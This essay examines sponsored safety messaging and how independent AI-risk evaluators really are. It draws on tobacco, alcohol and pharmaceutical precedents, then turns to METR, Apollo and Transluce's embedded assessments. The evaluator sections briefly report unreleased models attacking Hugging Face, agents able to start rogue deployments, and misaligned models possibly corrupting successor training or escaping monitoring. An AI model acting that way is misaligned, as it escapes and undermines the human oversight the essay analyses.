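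The law is therefore strictest about ads whose sponsor is already clear to the audience. World Cup viewers could easily tell that Anthropic had paid for the gravestones, but a mother on Instagram who heard that America must win the AI race had no practical way to find out who wanted her to believe it. Congress could require paid posts about public policy to name their sponsor, as television ads already do. The label on that post would have read "Build American AI", and she would still have needed the group's list of donors to know who funded the message.

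## What sponsored safety messages did in tobacco, alcohol and other industries

No published study seems to have measured how an AI company's safety message affects the people who see it. Tobacco and alcohol companies have paid for their own safety messages for decades, and researchers have had time to compare them with messages from health agencies. The tobacco record is the most complete because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release internal documents.

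### What tobacco companies wanted from their youth programs

Cigarette companies began paying for programs against teenage smoking in the 1980s. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, concluded that the companies wanted to prevent laws that would restrict their business. The researchers had analyzed nearly 500 industry documents, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002). In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its "youth initiatives" successful if legislators passed fewer laws "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" and more laws that favored the industry.

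The researchers found no document in which a company had studied whether its program reduced smoking. But in the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, asked its lobbyists to rate the programs as a legislative tool. *Harmful Marketing* describes how the industry introduced a campaign aimed at parents in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people. The programs also gave companies a defense in court, as *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* points out.

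In 1990 the Tobacco Institute launched "It's the Law", which supplied shops with signs and training materials about not selling cigarettes to minors. The next year, the researchers DiFranza and Brown checked 156 Massachusetts retailers and found only seven in the program. Six of those seven were willing to sell to minors, as were 88% of the others. In 1996 the Tobacco Institute nevertheless cited a successor program, "We Card", as a reason the government did not need to ban cigarette advertising near schools.

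British companies used voluntary agreements in a similar way. A 1989 planning document shows that they knew the agreements didn't work but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain access to ministers, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

These documents are strong evidence of motive, but they don't settle whether the programs worked. A program that a company started for selfish reasons could still keep some children from smoking.

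### What the anti-smoking ads did to teenagers

From 1998 to 2002 Philip Morris ran a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke", in which confident young people explained why they had decided against cigarettes. In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation started a competing campaign, "truth", about how cigarette companies marketed to teenagers and hid the dangers. One of its ads, "Body Bags", told viewers that the industry's product killed 1,200 people a day. The foundation was created under a 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and 46 states. The companies paid for "truth" but did not control its content.

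*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's ads, using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before "truth" began and one ten months later. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco views. Those who had seen the Philip Morris ads generally did not, and they were more open to smoking.

This result has two weaknesses. Teenagers who were already curious about smoking may have paid more attention to a cigarette company's ads, so the ads may not have caused their curiosity. The researchers were also not neutral, since the second author, Cheryl Healton, ran the foundation that made "truth" (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002, *Getting to the Truth*, the foundation's own report on the surveys).

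Two later studies addressed the first weakness. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, surveyed the same students three times between 2000 and 2002. This let them look only at students who at first had no plans to smoke and see which of them changed their minds. Of 34,740 students, 16,327 completed all three surveys. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company*, used television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than students' memories, to estimate how many of the companies' ads an average teenager in each market had seen. They combined these estimates with surveys of 103,172 students.

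Both teams reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 5% of students who rarely saw "Think. Don't Smoke" came to expect that they would smoke soon, a ratio of 1.76 implies that about 8.5% of students who often saw it came to expect the same. The last two rows of the table are from Wakefield's team and the rest are from Davis's.

| Campaign | Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio |
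|---|---|---|---|
| "truth" | Saw it often or rarely | Expects to smoke soon | 0.48 |
| "truth" | Saw it often or rarely | Began smoking | 0.75 |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Saw it often or rarely | Expects to smoke soon | 1.76 |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Saw it often or rarely | Began smoking | No significant difference |
| Company ads aimed at parents | Each additional viewing, grades 10 and 12 | Intends to smoke in the future | 1.12 |
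| Company ads aimed at parents | Each additional viewing, grades 10 and 12 | Smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 |

The figure of 1.76 is weaker evidence against "Think. Don't Smoke" than it looks. Davis's team measured intentions in five ways, and the campaign was associated with a worse result on only one of them. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who often saw the campaign were more likely to hold three of the anti-smoking beliefs. The evidence for "truth" is also limited. The study began as an experiment in which some communities, chosen at random, received extra "truth" ads, but Davis and colleagues acknowledge that it produced no significant differences in outcomes between communities. The favorable figures come from comparing students who remembered the ads with students who didn't.

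Wakefield and colleagues found that the companies' ads aimed at teenagers had little relation to smoking. The ads that urged parents to talk to their children were associated with more smoking, perhaps because older teenagers resent being told what to do. If 20% of students had smoked in the past month, one more viewing of a parent ad would be associated with a rise to about 22%. That is a large increase for one viewing, so other differences between media markets may explain part of it, although the researchers adjusted for tobacco policies and other anti-smoking ads.

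Their method can detect benefits from anti-smoking ads. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, cites a 2005 study that used the same method and found that state-funded campaigns reduced smoking.

The studies are good evidence that the company campaigns failed to reduce teenage smoking, and weaker evidence that they increased it. Philip Morris may not have seen this as a failure. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that Carolyn Levy, who directed the company's youth programs, admitted at a trial that the programs aimed to delay smoking until age 18.

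### Telling drinkers to be responsible

Health agencies introduced "responsible drinking" slogans in the early 1970s, and alcohol companies later adopted them. Neither US federal rules nor the industry's own codes require such statements in ads, according to *Defining strategies for promoting product through 'drink responsibly' messages in magazine ads* (2014). For that study, Katherine Clegg Smith and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University examined 1,795 magazine ads from 2008 to 2010. They found a responsibility message in 87% of them, but none of the messages gave specifics, Smith said in *The alcohol industry doesn't want you to drink responsibly* (2014).

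Of the "drink responsibly" messages studied in alcohol ads, 88% helped to promote the drink, according to Social Work Today's *'Drink Responsibly' Messages in Alcohol Ads Promote Products* (2014). One vodka ad showed a generous pour and implied that the drinker had been partying all night, then advised readers in small lettering to enjoy the product responsibly.

Telling people to drink "responsibly" leaves each drinker to decide how much is too much. Advertisers could easily quote specific limits, such as those in Australia's health guidelines, which recommend no more than two standard drinks on any day to limit the lifetime risk, and no more than four on a single occasion.

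*Should I drink responsibly, safely or properly?* (Jones, Hall and Kypri, 2017) examined how Australians understood messages about responsible drinking. Several of the messages came from DrinkWise, which the alcohol industry founded and funds. Its campaign "How to drink properly" starred a suave cartoon character who warned against drinking "like an amateur". The researchers showed a still from the campaign to 180 people in shopping districts and asked what "properly" meant, allowing more than one answer. About half (52%) chose knowing your limits, but 24% chose looking cool when you drink, and only 16% chose staying sober.

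In a second survey, 480 people watched whole commercials and described the main message in their own words. The researchers concluded that a government ad, "Know when to say when", was clear and the industry's ads were ambiguous, but their figures show a smaller difference. Among those who saw the government ad, 52% said the message was to know when to stop, compared with 46% for the industry's "How to drink properly". Only 3% thought the message of that industry ad was to drink more. A Budweiser ad about a man whose dog waits for him at home was harder to interpret. Only 36% understood it as a warning about drunk driving, while 28% thought it was about friendship or pets.

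The ad that the largest share of viewers (40%) said would change their behavior also came from DrinkWise. It showed a boy fetching his father a beer, with the line "Kids absorb your drinking". By viewers' own accounts, then, an industry-funded message can be both clear and persuasive, though Jones and colleagues did not measure how much anyone drank afterward.

### Goodwill for the sponsor

A campaign that doesn't change behavior can still improve the sponsor's reputation. Henriksen and Fortmann (2002) showed California undergraduates four Philip Morris ads about the company's charitable work. The students thought better of the company than a control group did, and opinions improved most among those who had not known that it sold cigarettes. In a later experiment, teenagers who saw tobacco companies' smoking prevention ads became more sympathetic to the companies than those who saw ads from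 the "truth" anti-smoking campaign or ads about drunk driving. *Visual Attention to Alcohol Cues and Responsible Drinking Statements Within Alcohol Advertisements* cites evidence that health campaigns sponsored by alcohol brands maintain or improve opinions of the brand.

Goodwill helps a company when legislators are deciding whether to regulate it. A vague voluntary message also costs much less than a specific compulsory one. *Testing the Effectiveness of Enhanced Alcohol Warning Labels* describes a study in Yukon, Canada, designed to test labels that warned drinkers about cancer and gave national drinking guidelines. The researchers had to change the study after alcohol industry representatives tried to disrupt it. *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review, reports that labels the industry sponsors or prompts tend to be small and hard to remember.

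Sponsors also gain from shifting responsibility to users. *Distilling the curriculum* found that school programs funded by alcohol companies focused on young people's choices and peer pressure, much as tobacco companies' programs had. Such lessons can be accurate, since peer pressure does influence teenagers, but they leave out the companies' advertising, which legislators could restrict.

### Research that companies pay for

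Sponsors can also influence the evidence about whether a product or program works. In the late 1990s the cigarette companies Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson began promoting LifeSkills Training, a school course that had reduced smoking in government-funded trials. The companies' evaluators followed students who took the course and a control group, and smoking rose in both. The control group was there to show whether smoking rose more slowly among students who took the course, but the evaluators never tested this. They said the two groups were too different to compare.

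Medicine has much better data on sponsorship because most published trials declare who paid for them. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the subject in a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

Lundh's team found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report results that favored the product (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would, with a confidence interval of 59 to 69. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions, or 67 in 100 from the same baseline, though the evidence for this was of lower quality.

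Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work. But the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83), which the choice of drugs can't easily explain.

By standard measures of quality, the sponsored trials did about as well as the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh's team concluded that the usual checks don't detect the bias. For instance, a company could run an otherwise flawless trial that tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's.

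Partial industry funding may affect results less than full funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both shares are probably higher than for trials in general, since successful trials attract more citations.

An AI company that tests its own models could likewise do every test competently and still mislead people by its choice of tests.

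### How far the comparison with AI holds

By the time Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke", outside scientists had long since proved that smoking kills, and the industry had spent decades disputing it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, assert a danger that many experts still dispute, and they hold much of the evidence about it. Scientists could count lung cancer deaths without a cigarette company's permission, but outsiders can test Anthropic's unreleased models only if Anthropic agrees. An independent campaign modeled on "truth" could easily publicize the AI companies' lobbying and broken promises, but would have much more trouble telling people how large the danger is.

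The tobacco companies' motives are not evidence of Anthropic's. Critics can prove what Philip Morris wanted because they have its memos, and no court has released a comparable collection from an AI company. Based on those memos, critics could ask for records of how Anthropic evaluated its World Cup commercial. If Anthropic measured whether viewers thought better of the company but not what they learned about AI, its evaluation would resemble the tobacco companies'.

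The effect on teenagers' intentions probably doesn't carry over either, because a teenager who sees an anti-smoking ad can decide not to smoke, while someone who uses Claude in moderation does nothing to prevent extinction. AI companies can ask users to be responsible about nearer harms, such as relying on a chatbot's medical advice. When they warn about extinction, they assign responsibility to rivals who won't stop and governments that haven't acted.

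Goodwill is more likely to carry over to AI companies, though the evidence so far is poor. Philip Morris gained most among people who did not know what it sold. Anthropic, by contrast, put its name on a commercial about the dangers of its own product, and many viewers mocked the commercial. The tobacco and alcohol studies are a better guide to messages whose sponsor is hard to identify, such as the Instagram videos that Build American AI paid for.

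The comparison is most useful for judging laws. Tobacco companies told legislators that voluntary programs made regulation unnecessary, while Altman and Amodei have asked for regulation. But tobacco companies also supported some laws on sales to minors, including state bills that prohibited towns from passing stricter ones. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would similarly have overridden some state laws. A national law could be stronger than all the local ones it replaces, so legislators should compare the protection they would gain with the protection they would lose.

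### Industries that warned of catastrophe

Genetic engineering is a closer match for AI in one respect, because its pioneers warned of a disaster that nobody had yet observed. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. Researchers largely complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. The US government issued guidelines the next year, and the disaster the scientists feared did not happen.

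Berg's group shows that experts can sincerely warn about their own work and then pause it. But most of its members were academics who gave up some months of research, while AI companies have billions of dollars in computing contracts. The group's warning also left scientists with much of the power over the rules. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, so even an honest warning followed by a real pause may have helped prevent stronger regulation.

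Nuclear power companies reassured the public, but in the 1950s they told Congress that they could not risk building reactors without protection from the cost of a terrible accident. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. The danger was real, but the companies also profited from warning legislators about it. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI catastrophe. If AI companies use that argument to seek a cap on their own liability, their warnings will deserve suspicion for the same reason.

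The nuclear industry also produced one of the better examples of company-funded safety work. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Each company had a selfish reason to want strict inspections, because a disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them. A federal regulator could also shut down a dangerous plant, whereas no US regulator has comparable power over AI models.

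Chlorofluorocarbons are chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1975 DuPont, their largest producer, promised in advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. It then spent years disputing the evidence and opposing regulation. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out the chemicals, within two weeks of a NASA-led panel's report that ozone was declining over much of the world. By then governments had signed a treaty that would limit its competitors as well, and the company was developing substitutes to sell.

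DuPont kept its promise late and under favorable conditions, but it was not the only judge of whether the evidence was good enough, because scientists elsewhere could measure the ozone layer with their own instruments. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether its February policy requires a delay.

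## What independence requires of those who speak about AI risk

Atmospheric scientists could contradict DuPont because they had their own instruments and did not depend on the company. Hardly anyone who speaks about unreleased AI models has both advantages. A researcher at Anthropic can study the company's unreleased models but needs permission to describe them in public. Most professors are free to discuss those models but have never seen them.

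An audience therefore learns little from hearing a speaker called "independent." The word covers at least six things, and outsiders can check most of them separately.

| What to check | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Income | Does an AI company pay the speaker, or fund whoever does? |
| Shares | Does the speaker gain or lose money when the company's value changes? |
| Access | Which models, data and staff has the speaker seen, and who can end that access? |
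| Right to publish | Can the company block or delay what the speaker has found? |
| Editorial control | Can the company choose the questions or change the wording? |
| Ties | Does the speaker have friends, relatives or job prospects at the company? |

The direction of an interest matters as well, since a warning is more believable from someone whose shares would lose value because of it.

### Why access usually brings dependence

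Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what outside testers miss. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tried to corrupt the training of its successor. Testing the final version also doesn't reveal whether the company's monitors cover everything its agents do. The problem that led to the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside companies, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

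Evaluators with access to AI companies have already made findings that outsiders could not have made. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than they had given evaluators before. METR concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", though not to protect them well against security measures. METR published the report in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

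METR could write that report only because the companies chose to cooperate, and any of them could refuse next time. But an evaluator inside a company can still be useful, even if the company blocks some of its findings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unreleased model has a dangerous flaw. An outsider who tests only finished models finds it 20% of the time and always publishes. An evaluator inside the company finds it 80% of the time, but the company blocks half of those findings. The public then hears about the flaw from the inside evaluator 40% of the time, twice as often as from the outsider.

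The harm comes from misplaced trust. Suppose people initially see a 30% chance of such a flaw, and the inside evaluator reports nothing. They should lower their estimate to about 20% if they know how often the company blocks findings, but they will lower it to about 8% if they assume it blocks none. An evaluator who can at least tell the public that the company has withheld something prevents much of that error.

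### Former employees

People who have left an AI company know its work from the inside and no longer need a manager's approval to speak. But in May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

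Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back former employees' shares. He said OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise in return. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also barred criticism. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

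Before May 2024, the silence of former OpenAI staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints. Kokotajlo's refusal to give up his right to criticize the company was a costly signal in Spence's sense, because someone who thought OpenAI was safe had little reason to risk so much money for that right.

OpenAI's reversal freed people to speak but left many of them with shares in the company. Shareholders in a private company usually need its cooperation to sell their shares, so a former employee may still want to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's former staff have less reason to worry about this now that its shares trade publicly, but they can still lose money when the price falls.

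In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for a "right to warn" in an open letter. According to Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*, they wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who go public when those channels fail. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

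A dispute at OpenAI has since tested that idea. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 the company fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organization.

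Readers can't tell from the public statements who is right. Either way, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking up, because few will study the details before deciding it is safer to say nothing. In a letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Jacob Coxon was describing companies he had just left or was leaving, but Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and never worked with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

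### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

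OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce and Goodfire study how models behave and what happens inside them. The terms differ a good deal. For Anthropic, those in the table come from EconoTimes and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For OpenAI, they come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's further posts, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

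| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results about models it uses only internally |

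Transluce's last restriction is the most serious here. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so Transluce could find a similar danger in a similar model and be unable to tell the public. It would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, but this is a safeguard only if the committee acts on them.

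*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps unverified remarks out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI delay an awkward finding by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may tell the public when that happens. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested but did not get.

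Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of OpenAI's assessors in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," where employees talk to one another at work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they discuss anything of substance. A worried employee who remembered the October firings might not contact Apollo.

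Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise, though he was glad it exists and thought the assessors were well chosen. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access.

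The evaluators also differ in their income and their ties to AI companies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire has ties to two competitors.

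Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard better than Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic. In December 2025, Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is big enough to survive without that business, but the people who run the partnership would not welcome a damning report on Anthropic.

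### What METR was able to publish

A review from 20 October is the best evidence so far of how Anthropic treats criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The METR researchers thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

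Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor points after hearing Anthropic's comments. The review came out six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. A company about to sell shares had an obvious reason to suppress such a document, so allowing its publication counts in Anthropic's favor.

The review would be stronger evidence if the public could tell when a company had vetoed one. The public sees only the reviews a company allows, so one harsh review shows that Anthropic sometimes permits criticism, but not that it always does. The review also doesn't test the new arrangement, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal document and had started before METR's team moved in.

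In an earlier review, METR (2026) had likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion and rejected its reasoning. It agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but partly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A skeptic could say that this is a comfortable way to criticize a company, since the main conclusion is always that the risk is low. That conclusion may also have been correct. To know whether METR would challenge a company on more than its reasoning, we would need to see what it does when it thinks a conclusion is wrong.

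In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

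The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it would also have been accurate for 1.3. Only someone who had read the private version could tell readers which figure was closer, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore got METR's judgment and an honest account of what was left out, but not enough evidence to check the judgment themselves.

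### Who pays the nonprofits

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which the conference organizer TED runs. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive.

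*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also received $10 million through a RAND program funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

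The financial part of this case is weak. Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR. METR's list of supporters shows a more direct connection. It includes donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But a donor who gains when Anthropic does well would need some way to reward METR for a gentle review, and METR has published harsh ones.

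Social ties are harder to dismiss, because a reviewer can soften a sentence about a friend's work without noticing. Gyges's best objection, which requires no suspicion of anyone, is that METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Amodei had compared the plan to placing supervisors inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its government supervisors. METR has been more modest, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

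Other nonprofits differ in their funding and their ties to AI companies. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Anthropic's investors through Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and still published a statement in November 2026 that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. But the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Elon Musk's xAI, an Anthropic competitor, for a token salary. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, so it is financially independent of the AI companies it campaigns against.

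### A critic on OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano has held more of these positions than almost anyone. After leading OpenAI's alignment work, he founded the research center from which METR later split off, and he also worked for the US government's AI safety institute. He has been on the OpenAI Foundation's board since September 2026 and sits on the committee that will receive Transluce's full findings.

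In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. A week later he said on a podcast that the situation looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

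He said the risk was more like 10% than 1%, which doesn't necessarily mean that his estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks, as the headline suggests. Someone who still believed 4% could have said the same, since 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. Some of the increase is probably real, though, because he cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month.

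Christiano stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. Listeners therefore know whose opinion they are hearing, but a director can't repeat what he learns in confidence, even when speaking for himself. If the committee's papers had changed his mind, he could give his new estimate but couldn't explain what had changed it.

Christiano's advice went against OpenAI's commercial interest. He said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security is too weak to prevent theft of the results. OpenAI may still benefit from him, since a board with a well-known critic on it looks more responsible. He offered a sensible answer to that problem in September, when he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He didn't say in that statement whether OpenAI pays him or whether he still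 owns shares from his years there, though he could have disclosed both in one more sentence.

### Universities and governments

University professors often have job security and the freedom to publish, but many also receive company funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry program that recruited scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of secondhand smoke.

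The count shows how common industry funding is but doesn't measure its effect. A professor with a Google grant may still criticize Google, and one without a grant may hope to get one. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because cigarette companies paid scientists to support a particular conclusion, while many technology grants pay for work that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The funding may have more influence on which topics researchers choose, as it does with creators paid by nonprofits.

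Even with grants, academics can usually test only the models that the public can already use, and the companies' terms of service can also forbid attempts to make a model misbehave. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. Researchers who fear losing their accounts have the same problem as METR, on a smaller scale.

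Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and has technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has tested several models before release, but companies give it that access voluntarily. The British government also wants these companies' help with public services. In February 2025, on the day it announced the institute's current name, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. A minister who had just promised voters better services through ChatGPT might be reluctant to publish a critical report about it.

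The International AI Safety Report is probably the major source least dependent on companies. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The writers, not the governments, decided what it said. But it summarizes evidence that is already available. The writers could not have discovered the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97, because Anthropic had not published the second number.

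### Interests that have nothing to do with companies

Someone who takes no money from AI companies can still benefit from people being more or less worried about AI. ControlAI, for example, depends on worried donors. METR would have less reason to exist if everyone agreed that AI agents were harmless, and Apollo Research promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on its website. Academics who have spent years dismissing the risk, or warning about it, would find it embarrassing to change their minds. Governments may play down a danger that could slow their own industry, or exaggerate one that comes from a rival country.

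Bengio's case shows that an independent speaker may still be biased. He runs no AI company, and the report he chairs presents several sides of the debate. But he has publicly warned of extinction since 2023 and has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build safer AI. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, there is little reason to accuse him of a reporting bias, but he may have a knowledge bias, as may anyone who has argued about one question for years.

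The concern about company money remains despite these interests, because companies currently hold most of the power to withhold evidence, and that power matters more than having an opinion about the evidence. OpenAI can publish a reply if ControlAI exaggerates, but ControlAI may never learn of a test result that OpenAI hides. People with opposite biases can also correct one another when they look at the same evidence. If METR and a committed skeptic both read Anthropic's private report and agreed, their agreement would be worth more than another statement from people who already agreed.

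### Disclosure

Asking speakers to disclose their conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment with the jar of coins, disclosure raised the biased advisers' average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. Some advisers may have expected people to discount their advice and raised their figures to compensate. Others may have felt that disclosing the conflict gave them permission to exaggerate.

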